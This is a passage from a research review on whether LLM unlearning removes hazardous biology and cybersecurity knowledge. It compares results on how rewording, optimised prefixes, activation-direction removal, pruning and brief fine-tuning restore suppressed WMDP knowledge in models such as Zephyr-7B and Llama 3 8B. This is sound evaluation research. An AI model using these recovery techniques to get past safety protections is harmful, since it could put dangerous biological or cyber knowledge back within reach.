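where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the landscape curves. At the bottom of a valley the middle term vanishes, and a move of size $d$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}hd^2$. For a move of size 0.1, that is 0.05 when $h = 10$ and 5 when $h = 1000$. In a sharp minimum, a tiny change to the weights is enough to bring the forgotten text back.

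To map the loss landscape, Fan and colleagues took Zephyr-7B after NPO, shifted its weights by varying amounts along two random directions, and plotted its prediction error on the forget set. The unlearned model's error was high, as intended, but changed sharply with small shifts in the weights. Brief further training on a few forget texts, which they call a relearning attack, raised the model's WMDP biology accuracy from 26% to as much as 63%, roughly its level before unlearning.

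The plots alone are weak evidence, because they show only two directions out of seven billion and cannot establish that the sharpness causes the recovery. Fan and colleagues provided better evidence by altering NPO to flatten the loss landscape around the final model, after which the same relearning recovered less of the unlearned knowledge. The altered training may also have changed how far the weights moved, or which ones moved, so this result does not fully isolate the effect of sharpness.

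Łucki and colleagues seem to point the other way, remarking that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it resisted their attacks better than RMU or refusal training did. In their main comparison of several attacks that use access to the model's internals, the most effective one against the NPO model was brief further training, which brought its WMDP biology score back to 47.4%. The most effective one against the RMU model was removing certain directions from its activations, which brought its score back to 64.7%. Reading answers directly from the intermediate layers was an exception to this pattern, yielding 38.6% from the NPO model and only 31.8% from the RMU model.

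Part of NPO's advantage may come from general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at answering questions in general will score lower on biology even if an attack restores all its biology knowledge. But the NPO model lost only six points on MMLU, and its best biology score in that comparison was 17 points below the original model's, so damage probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

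The two findings are easier to reconcile if "deep" refers to how widely a method spreads its changes through the network. RMU concentrates its changes in three layers, whereas NPO can adjust the whole network. An attacker who removes one direction from the activations, or a small set of weights, may therefore reverse most of RMU's suppression but only some of NPO's. Further training can change all the weights at once, and if NPO has left the model in a sharp minimum, small changes are enough. Consistent with this, Łucki and colleagues found that enough further training, even on text from the retain set, fully restored the biology score for every method they tested, including NPO. The suppression was apparently more spread out in their NPO model than in their RMU model, but the NPO model still contained the knowledge.

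Fan and colleagues also found that NPO is quite shallow in one respect, because it barely changes how the model begins its answer to an adversarial prompt. They measured how far the unlearned model's predictions differed from the original model's at each token of the reply, and the difference was small for the first few tokens.

Sharpness describes how much effort it takes to undo unlearning, not whether the knowledge is present. At a flat minimum, no small change to the weights brings back the forgotten text. A larger change might, and an attacker who has the weights can make changes of any size.

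## How much can a casual user recover by prompting?

Unlearning ought to work best against a user who can only type prompts. Li and colleagues claimed that jailbreaks cannot recover unlearned knowledge, and supported this with a small experiment. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP and altered each slightly so that Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, refused to answer. They then ran an automated attack that searches for text to overcome the refusal. The attack worked on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing.

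Li and colleagues tested this attack with only two questions on one model and call the experiment qualitative, so the evidence is weak. A casual user could not run the attack, because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients that show which changes to the text would help. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes the attack's failure to RMU making these gradients unreliable, so that the search changes the wrong words. If that is right, the failure is not evidence that the model lost the knowledge. Rewording a question by hand uses no gradients, so it might work where this attack did not.

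### Rewording the question

Doshi and Stickland tried ordinary rewording on their LLMU and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They put worked multiple-choice examples on unrelated subjects before the question, paraphrased it, or translated it. Some paraphrases used plainer vocabulary, on the theory that an unlearned model reacts to technical terms. They tried about forty variations and reported the most successful for each model.

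The paper's headline result is that simple prompting raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. This largest relative gain came from Llama 3 8B after unlearning with LLMU, where rewording the cybersecurity questions raised the score from 1.0% to 17.8%. That is still below the 25% expected from blind guessing and the original model's 46.6%.

A score of 1% is possible because Doshi and Stickland counted a failure to answer as an error, so a model that writes nonsense gets almost no questions right, whatever it knows. Even large percentage gains from such a low score can mean little. If the Llama model had begun to answer every cybersecurity question at random, without recovering any knowledge, its score would have risen from 1% to 25%, a gain of 2,400%.

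Doshi and Stickland made this problem worse by choosing most of their models because they scored below 20%. A version that had lost its knowledge of biology and guessed every answer would have scored about 25%, so this rule would have excluded it. The rule favoured versions that often failed to answer, which are presumably the most likely to be suppressing knowledge. The results are still informative about those models, but less so about LLMU or RMU in general.

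### Accuracy when answered

Doshi and Stickland report the model's accuracy on the questions it did answer, which is the figure needed to resolve this. Let $s$ be the share of all questions that the model gets right and $a$ the share it gets right among those it answers. The share it answers is then $s/a$.

After LLMU, Llama 3 8B answered about 5% of the WMDP biology questions and got 59.4% of those right ($a$), which gave it a score of 3.0% across all questions ($s$). With the best rewording, a translation, it answered about 77% of the questions, and $s$ rose to 37.4% while $a$ fell to 48.6%. It went from 38 right out of about 64 answers to 476 right out of about 980, where guessing would have got about 245 right. The model did recover knowledge, since it was right nearly twice as often as a guesser. But the reported gain of 1,150% comes entirely from the model answering more often, because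 its answers became less accurate on average.

A fairer comparison gives the model credit for guessing wherever it did not answer. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, use this convention when they plot the accuracy of written answers. The adjusted score is

$$s' = s + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{s}{a}\right).$$

For the Llama model, the adjusted figure is 27% with the plain question and 43% with the translation. The original model scored 71.0%. The table shows all the WMDP results from Doshi and Stickland with the same adjustment.

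| Model and test | Before unlearning | Raw score, plain question | Raw score, best rewording | Reported gain | Adjusted, plain question | Adjusted, best rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 1,150% | 27% | 43% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 97% | 27% | 29% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 37% | 37% | 31% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 101% | 30% | 31% |
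| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 1,750% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 173% | 27% | 26% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 127% | 29% | 33% |

Most of the gains nearly disappear in the adjusted scores, with the clear exception of Llama with LLMU on both subjects. For Zephyr with LLMU on biology, the adjusted score falls. The best rewording got almost three times as many answers from this model as the plain question did, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 68.9% to 33.3%, and the raw score ended at 25.4%, which is chance level. Here the plain question gave better evidence that knowledge remained than the rewording did.

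The adjusted scores may understate what rewording can do, because Doshi and Stickland picked the best rewording by its raw score, and another might have produced fewer but better answers. They also don't report how the original models scored on the reworded questions. A model with seven or eight billion parameters may well do worse on a biology question in translation than in English. If so, 43% could be a large part of what the original Llama model would have scored in the same language.

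The adjustment also assumes that the model would do no better than guessing on the questions it leaves unanswered. Jang and colleagues' results allow a check of this for Zephyr-7B with RMU, because they recorded both the written answers and which of the four letters had the highest probability, even when the model wrote something else. The model wrote a valid letter for only 36.9% of the biology questions and got 38.7% of those right, for a raw score of 14.3%. The adjustment raises this to 30.1%. Taking the most probable letter for every question gave 30.2%. On the questions without a valid written answer, the most probable letter was right 25.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. So at least for this model, the four probabilities showed no sign of knowledge on the unanswered questions. Nobody seems to have made the same check on the LLMU models, where it would be more interesting because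 their accuracy on answered questions is very high.

Low cybersecurity scores also need correcting for questions that test harmless knowledge, which unlearning need not remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that reviewers judged 20 of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions to be of this kind, such as which command changes a file's permissions. If a model starts at 58%, as the open model Gemma 2 9B did in that work, and falls to chance on only the 108 hazardous questions, it will score about 30% overall. The same calculation gives 28% for Llama 3 8B. The 33% that rewording recovered after LLMU is therefore about five points above what a well-unlearned model might score, although it is eight points above chance.

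### Ordinary biology leaks more than WMDP biology

Doshi and Stickland tested the models that had unlearned Wikipedia biology on the MMLU subjects related to biology and medicine. Rewording recovered more here. The raw score of Llama 3 8B rose from 11.7% to 39.6% after LLMU and from 13.6% to 37.6% after RMU, compared with 69.6% before unlearning. Adjusted for unanswered questions, these are rises from roughly 32% to 49% and from roughly 29% to 40%. (They are only rough because the published accuracy is an average over subjects of different sizes.)

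Prompting recovered very little from the RMU model on WMDP, but it recovered 11 points here. This may be because "biology" covers everything from nutrition to medical genetics, so a question can more easily fall outside what the model learned to recognise during unlearning. The Wikipedia forget set was also deliberately untidy and included biographies of biologists. A developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge would probably have to work with a similar set.

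### Eight methods under the same kind of test

Jang and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 on a wider range of methods. They gave WMDP biology questions to versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 made with eight unlearning methods, after paraphrasing the questions, translating them or adding irrelevant text before them. They assumed that the user can see the model's outputs and next-token probabilities and knows which subject the developer tried to remove.

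One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM, 2024), failed badly. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but one kind of rewording raised it again to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The same rewording raised the accuracy of other models unlearned with ELM, from 28.9% to 47.2% for Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% for the base version of Llama 3 8B. These results do not have the problem that affects the LLMU figures, because the ELM models gave a valid letter about nine times in ten even on the plain questions, and they started above chance. Their accuracy therefore rose because they gave better answers, and not just because they answered more often.

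The other seven methods resisted rewording. When the most probable letter counted as the answer, rewording raised the score of Zephyr-7B with RMU from about 30% to at most about 34%. Part of that small rise is probably luck, since 34% is the highest of some twenty attempts. On Llama 3 8B with RMU, every score stayed between 25% and 29%. Two newer methods, representation rerouting and PullBack & proJect, also resisted rewording without an obvious loss of general ability.

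The remaining four methods were gradient difference, representation noising, a version of RMU with adversarial training, and TAR, which is meant to withstand tampering with the weights. Models unlearned with these methods also resisted, but they had lower general ability than the models they started from. Jang and colleagues suggest that this loss may explain part of the resistance. They measured general ability with only 100 questions from a shortened MMLU, which leaves a margin of error of about ten points either way, so their division between methods that damaged general ability and those that didn't is rather uncertain.

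Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many previously reported recoveries better than hidden knowledge does. Doshi and Stickland had concluded that unlearning teaches a model to filter harmful questions and that simple prompts get past the filter. Each paper is right about some methods. The adjusted scores mostly support Jang and colleagues for RMU on WMDP, but not for Llama with LLMU, a method they did not test. With ELM, a prompt can clearly reach knowledge that the model still has.

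There is some evidence that prompting works against RMU as well. Łucki and colleagues altered the WMDP biology questions to varying degrees, and at one setting the gap between Zephyr-7B with RMU and the original model shrank to 2.2 points. However, heavy alterations make questions harder for the original model too, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the RMU model improved. Altering the questions also recovered more knowledge from their models trained with NPO and with DPO (used here as a form of refusal training). An RMU version of Mixtral, a larger open model, improved by up to 29%.

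### The same score, very different models

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) proposed reporting a worst-case score next to the ordinary one. The worst-case score is the highest accuracy an unlearned model reaches under a set of attacks. On WMDP biology, Llama 3 8B scored similarly after RMU (25.0%) and after SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO (26.1%). The worst-case scores were 28.1% for RMU and 60.1% for SimNPO, against 69.1% for the model before unlearning. NPO itself went from 29.5% to 54.2%.

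These worst-case scores are an upper limit on what a casual user could get from the same prompts, and the real figure may be much lower. One of the attacks needs the model's weights, and some prompts include answered questions from WMDP itself to simulate a user who already has some knowledge of the field. The worst-case scores still show that a direct score near 25% is not enough to distinguish between these methods.

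Diamant and colleagues also used a language model to write 100 harmless expert-level questions close to the hazardous biology, to test how unlearning affected neighbouring knowledge. After RMU, the Llama model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 26%, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. The model strongly resisted attack but lost more or less all the neighbouring knowledge, so it's hard to call RMU precise. No human expert checked the biology questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few bad questions couldn't explain a fall from perfect accuracy to chance.

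RMU looks better on Zephyr-7B, where MMLU accuracy hardly changed, accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell by about half, and the worst-case score was 36.4%. General damage can't explain most of the model's resistance to prompting, so RMU seems to make its biology knowledge hard to recover this way.

### What a failed prompt leaves open

If a prompt supplies the knowledge it is meant to recover, which can happen without anyone noticing, a correct answer doesn't prove that the knowledge was in the weights. Diamant and colleagues tried a tool that uses a second language model to write and refine attack prompts, but dropped it because the prompts often contained clues or partial answers. The examples Doshi and Stickland used are less likely to give away the answer because they are on unrelated subjects.

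The number of attempts also matters. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) describes an early test for facts edited out of a model, which rephrases a question many times, samples several answers to each version and collects them all as candidates. This is reasonable for a leaked password, because the attacker can try each candidate. On four-choice questions, however, counting a success whenever any of many attempts is correct will soon produce successes by chance. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) report that automated prompt search raised the success rate on 100 WMDP biology questions from 21–32% to 31–93%, depending on the unlearning method. These figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy, because the search was guided by the correct answers, which a user trying to learn something from the model does not have.

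Failed prompts are much harder to interpret than successful ones. Most rewordings failed on ELM, for example, but in one set of runs on Zephyr-7B, Jang and colleagues tried ten, and while nine scored between 29% and 38%, the tenth scored 55%. Without that one, they would have reported that ELM leaked only a little, and they could not have told from the other nine results that this was wrong. They had no theory that predicted which rewording would work, and they leave the explanation to future research. A prompt can also lower the model's score. For Zephyr-7B with SimNPO, Diamant and colleagues' best attack scored 41.4%, compared with 45.6% when they asked directly.

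A casual user who rewords WMDP biology questions for Zephyr-7B with RMU can expect to gain a few points of accuracy at most. That protection is worth having for a model that users can reach only through a chat window. But an attack on the activations by Łucki and colleagues showed that the knowledge was still in the model, even though about forty rewordings in one study and about twenty in another had recovered very little of it.

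## What does access to the model's internals reveal?

Someone with a model's weights can do more than prompt it. They can read what the network computes partway through a question, cancel part of that computation, or delete some of the weights and see what changes. None of these steps adds any knowledge of biology, so if the model then answers correctly again, the weights must already have contained that knowledge.

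Łucki and colleagues ran the central experiment, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and trained the other two themselves, one with NPO plus a retain loss and one with DPO, which taught the model to prefer refusing questions on the hazardous topics. DPO is ordinary safety training, and nobody claims that it removes knowledge, so it serves as a baseline. If unlearning removes more knowledge than safety training does, attacks should recover much less from the RMU and NPO models than from the DPO model.

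The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, in percent.

| Test | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning (deleting a small set of weights) | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the question | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

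### What each test implies

Reading the intermediate layers doesn't change the model, so it can recover only what the model already computes. In the unprotected model, the correct answer becomes readable at layer 19 of 32. The DPO model still computes many correct answers but overrides them before the output. The share of correct answers read from its layers is 48.2% in the paper's table and 56% in its text, and either figure is the highest of the three methods. The NPO model computes them less often, and the RMU model hardly ever does. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports a similar override in a harmless setting, where suppressing one internal feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left its comprehension intact.

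The RMU result reverses when the attacker removes directions from the model's activations. A token's activations form a vector with thousands of dimensions, and removing a direction means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it. This took the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the unprotected model. RMU therefore leaves the biology knowledge in the model and blocks its use almost entirely through a signal that occupies very few directions. In the NPO and DPO models, such directions account for only part of the suppression.

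The signal in the RMU model is also easy to locate. Removing the directions at the three layers that RMU edits recovered everything, and removing only the layer 7 direction brought accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at any single layer brought accuracy to no more than about 38%, so these methods spread their suppression through the network. Removing directions also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. The attack itself may therefore have destroyed some of the biology knowledge that was not recovered, rather than unlearning having removed it.

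Pruning tests whether the suppression depends on weights that the model's other abilities don't need. For RMU it largely does, since deleting 0.9% of the weights recovered 24 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. Deleting 2.0% of the NPO model's weights recovered only 11 points, which implies that its suppression relies more on weights that its other abilities also use.

The prefix is text placed before a question, and it leaves the weights and the protection intact. Its success implies that all three methods depend on the model recognising hazardous questions, and that text alone can prevent this. Łucki and colleagues optimised each prefix on six questions and then used it on the whole test. The RMU model's gain of 24 points is about 305 more correct answers, so the prefix cannot simply have supplied the answers to those six. Finding such a prefix requires access to the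 weights, but a chatbot user without that access could copy and use it.

DPO's scores under attack all lie between 48% and 51%, while RMU's range from 32% to 65%. RMU would rank as the safest of the three methods if a tester only read the layers, but last, behind ordinary safety training, if the tester only removed directions. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. That is fair if the question is whether the knowledge is gone, but the methods don't all hide it in the same way. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), a study posted on an online forum, tested a variant of RMU on Llama 3 8B. Removing the direction that controls refusals cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but recovered no measurable biology knowledge. Refusal and unlearning therefore seem to be separate mechanisms in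 that model.

### Why RMU resists probes

A few months before that work, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) spent several days examining the same RMU model and reported the results in an informal note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They compared the model's activations on hazardous prompts with those of the original Zephyr-7B. The two matched closely through the early layers. At the start of layer 8, just after the layers that RMU edits, they diverged sharply and the RMU model's activations became much larger. The researchers describe this as flooding the model with "junk" in hazardous contexts.

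Łucki and colleagues traced the junk to individual words. In one test question, it began at the first syllable of "virulence", after which the layer 7 activations of almost all tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The original model showed no such pattern. The trigger is crude enough to disrupt harmless answers too. When the researchers asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing hands and then decayed into nonsense, presumably because each biological word in its reply added more noise.

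A probe reads a model's activations, but the knowledge is stored in its weights, and RMU leaves the weights of layers 8 to 31 unchanged. When the model is asked a hazardous question, these layers receive corrupted activations and compute nothing useful, so a probe finds no answer at any depth. If someone removes the corruption, the same layers receive something close to their normal input and produce the answer. Li and colleagues correctly reported that RMU resists probing, but that result doesn't show what an attacker could recover by removing the protection.

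Arditi and Chughtai's own attempt to clear the junk recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. They inferred that RMU has a shallow effect, which fills the activations with junk, and a deeper effect, which leaves some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is gone. To explain the deeper effect, they suggested that RMU turns neurons that once carried hazardous biology into neurons that write junk, which would destroy their original contribution. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

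Later results suggest that RMU removed little of the model's biology knowledge. Łucki and colleagues report that removing a single direction throughout the network raised accuracy to 54.2%. This recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy, which agrees well with Arditi and Chughtai's result. Removing a different direction at each layer, a slightly better attack, raised accuracy to 64.7% and recovered all of the loss, including the 29% that had looked like knowledge RMU had removed.

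*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports the same effect in a different model, Llama 3 8B. Removing directions raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning. Removing random directions produced no significant recovery, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network. An NPO version rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the input. A model unlearned with gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery. Further training on unrelated material recovered most of the 19 points still missing from the RMU model, which suggests that most of the missing knowledge had not been removed.

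In a reply to Arditi and Chughtai, one of RMU's developers was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning and thought "circuit breaking", the name of a successor method, might describe it better. That description seems right, because RMU interrupts the model's computation on hazardous text without removing the knowledge the computation would have used. This may be enough when users can only reach the model through an API.

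### Why a standard attack can fail for the wrong reason

The automated attack that Li and colleagues tried, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), changes the prompt piece by piece to make a chosen opening of the reply more likely. This is a reasonable aim against a model with refusal training, because a model that has started to comply will often continue.

Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the first part of a correct reply and let it continue, but it still produced gibberish. The hazardous words in the question had already filled the activations with noise, and the model could not recover. GCG would therefore have recovered no knowledge even if it had fully succeeded in making the model produce the chosen compliant opening. RMU also makes gradients unreliable. For both reasons, GCG can fail against a model that has kept all its biology knowledge, and the failure looks just like evidence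 that the knowledge was removed. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based unlearning can get misleadingly good results from this test. They found their optimised prefix with a version of the same kind of search, redesigned around what RMU does to the activations.

They therefore argue for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester works out how a particular defence operates and then builds an attack for it. A fixed set of attacks mostly shows whether a new defence resembles the old ones. They take the principle of adaptive evaluation from earlier research on machine-learning security, where defences often withstood the usual attacks but failed against one designed specifically for them.

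A tester who uses only the question format from a model's unlearning training can wrongly judge the model well protected. One early DPO version, trained only on questions in chat format, scored 28.7% on WMDP biology in that format and 46.8% on the same questions as plain text. Another, trained only on plain text, scored 26.2% on plain text and 38.2% in chat format. Łucki and colleagues mixed the two formats when they trained their final models.

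They also don't count one method as unlearning, although it gets better WMDP results than RMU. This method places a small detector in front of the language model and corrupts the input whenever the detector flags a hazardous topic. A test of outputs alone would rank it first, even though the language model keeps all the knowledge because its weights do not change.

Adaptive evaluation makes methods harder to compare, because the result depends on how much effort went into attacking each one. For example, Łucki and colleagues adjusted their prefix search specifically for RMU, so RMU's higher score in that row of the table may partly reflect the extra effort. Adaptive evaluation also has no clear stopping point, because a tester who finds nothing may have misunderstood the defence.

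### Does it matter that the attackers had the original model?

Łucki and colleagues assumed access to the model from before unlearning, or to an equivalent one. They used it, among other things, to identify the directions to remove. A real attacker with the original model would already have the knowledge and no reason to attack the unlearned copy, so the 64.7% is not an estimate of what a thief with only the unlearned weights would achieve.

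They reply that the test is meant to diagnose whether the knowledge left the weights, and that the original model helps locate the suppression. This reply works only if the attack does not also transfer the original model's answers to the unlearned model. Removing directions could hardly do that, because the attack removes the same directions for every question. A fixed subtraction cannot supply B as the answer to one question and D as the answer to the next, so those answers must come from the unlearned model's own weights.

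Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model, which could make successful unlearning look shallow. This is a serious problem for tests that train the model further, because further training can itself teach the model the knowledge being tested, but much less of a problem for tests that only read activations, cancel part of them or delete weights.

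Łucki and colleagues also identified directions using the unlearned model alone. The table shows the better of two such attempts for each method. The figures obtained using the original model differ slightly from those in the main comparison because they come from separate runs.

| Biology accuracy after removing directions | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
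| Without the original model | 54.6 | 49.4 | 56.1 |

Without the original model, the attack scores about ten points lower against RMU and no lower against the other two methods. It still recovers about 70% of the accuracy that RMU removed, though the RMU model's MMLU score drops by about three points. The objection therefore lowers the estimate of how much a real attacker could recover from the RMU model, but the knowledge was still in its weights.

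### Tampering as a forecast

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing a model's internals matters even when the model stays behind an API and users can't touch its activations. Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst output they find is only a lower bound on the worst output users could find. Che and colleagues therefore propose testing models with attacks that go beyond what users can do, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect.

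They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, the same eight that Jang and colleagues tested with reworded questions. They saved eight versions of the model from each method's training and added one public model, for a total of 65. They ran five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model. Two of the six alter activations, one deletes weights and three train the model further.

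To compare the methods before any attack, they defined an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, $W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology and $U$ is general usefulness. Usefulness is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on the conversation test MT-Bench. The original model scores 0, and a model that falls to chance on WMDP without losing any usefulness scores 1. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to move its activations for hazardous text away from their original direction, reduced WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01. The largest possible fall in accuracy was 0.45, so the score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96.

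The table shows the version of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 0.85 |
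| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.09 |

Prompt attacks raised accuracy by at most 14 points, and usually by only one or two. Tampering brought accuracy back to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth, TAR, resisted tampering, but its model had lost so much fluency that it scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so this resistance is of little use. The unlearning score doesn't reflect resistance to attacks because it includes only accuracy before an attack. The two methods with the highest unlearning scores, representation rerouting and ELM, returned to 66% and 71% after tampering.

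The largest gains came from further training, some of which used papers from the forget set, so the tampering column may include some relearning as well as recovery. It was still a useful warning about ELM, because the five prompt attacks that Che and colleagues tried badly underestimated what prompting could do. The best of them left their ELM model at 38%, but Jang and colleagues took another ELM version of Llama 3 8B to 59% just by rewording the questions.

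Che and colleagues tested this kind of forecast more systematically. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two forms of further training recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that the team members who built the defences could not see, and further training matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. In practice, a tester can therefore treat the result of further training as a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover.

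Gentler forms of tampering better indicated which models were more vulnerable. Models that were vulnerable to pruning, changes in their activations or training on harmless Wikipedia text also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. The relationship was weaker for the Institute's attack, and only pruning and training on harmless text still predicted its success.

Different attacks also had much in common. In a principal component analysis, which reduces a large table of numbers to a few underlying patterns, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. The prompt attacks were the most alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so a tester who has run several of them learns little from another. Adding tampering results modestly improved predictions of worst-case prompt success, raising the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.77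 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks, but it did not help predict the average success of prompt attacks.

These results rest on less evidence than 65 independent models would provide, because all 65 descend from Llama 3 8B and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and report no formal significance test for their correlations. The forecasts also carried over poorly to the Institute's own test of dual-use biology, where the success of tampering on WMDP was a poor predictor of the same models' results.

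Further training also doesn't always give an upper limit on what other attacks can achieve. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B from other developers, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training beat the ordinary prompt attacks on all eight, but a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs generally did better than tampering with the model.

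Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, so tampering tests are justified for these models even if they don't predict other kinds of attack. Yet Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention any such tests before release. *TamperBench* (2026) has since made this testing easier to organise by collecting tampering attacks and defences in a shared toolkit. It measures a model's general ability as well as its harmfulness after each attack, so that testers can distinguish a defence that resists tampering from one that has broken the model.

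## Does fine-tuning uncover old knowledge or teach it again?

Fine-tuning recovers more from unlearned models than most other attacks do, but its results are harder to interpret. Suppose someone trains an unlearned model on virology papers from the forget set, and the model then answers virology questions correctly. It could get the same score because the knowledge stayed in the weights and the training only undid whatever suppressed it, or because the unlearning worked and the model learned virology again from the papers.

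An experimenter can avoid this problem by training the model on text that doesn't contain the answers, or by training it on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that nobody could infer from them.

### Training on text without the answers

Łucki and colleagues trained their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, a retain set of papers on ordinary biology, or Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

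| Model | Before further training | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten retain-set examples raised its score by 31.7 points, to within three points of the unprotected model's. That gain is about 400 more correct answers. Ten texts on ordinary biology cannot contain the answers to 400 questions on hazardous biology, so nearly all of those answers must already have been in the weights. The fine-tuning lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. All three models recovered fully after fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples.

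The forget-set examples, which cover the hazardous topics, helped only a little more than text on ordinary biology. They should have helped much more if the models had been learning the subject from scratch. But the comparison is rough, because the numbers of examples differ.

The ten examples are somewhat closer to the hazardous knowledge than Łucki and colleagues suggest by calling them unrelated. They come from the same science, and for the NPO and DPO models the researchers had turned the texts into multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The researchers also don't report what the same training does to the unprotected model. Practice with such questions might explain a few points, but hardly the full 23-point gain for NPO or the 29-point gain for DPO.

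There was less to recover on cybersecurity, because the unprotected model scored only 42.6%. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, the NPO model's from 32.7% to 40.0% and the DPO model's from 33.5% to 40.0%.

Doshi and Stickland trained their LLMU and RMU models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages not selected for biology. The table shows the scores after this training, with each original model's score in brackets. The last column is for the models that had unlearned Wikipedia biology.

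| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Biology subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.2% (66.3%) | 41.8% (42.0%) | 64.7% (64.6%) |
| Zephyr, RMU | 65.7% (66.3%) | 41.1% (42.0%) | 59.9% (64.6%) |
| Llama, LLMU | 72.7% (71.0%) | 47.1% (46.6%) | 71.3% (69.6%) |
| Llama, RMU | 72.0% (71.0%) | 46.8% (46.6%) | 69.5% (69.6%) |

In most cases, a tenth of this training was enough for a complete recovery. Web pages include some biology, so the text was not strictly free of answers. But every WMDP score returned to within two points of that model's original score. If the web text had taught the models biology from nothing, we would not expect each model's score to end up so close to where it started.

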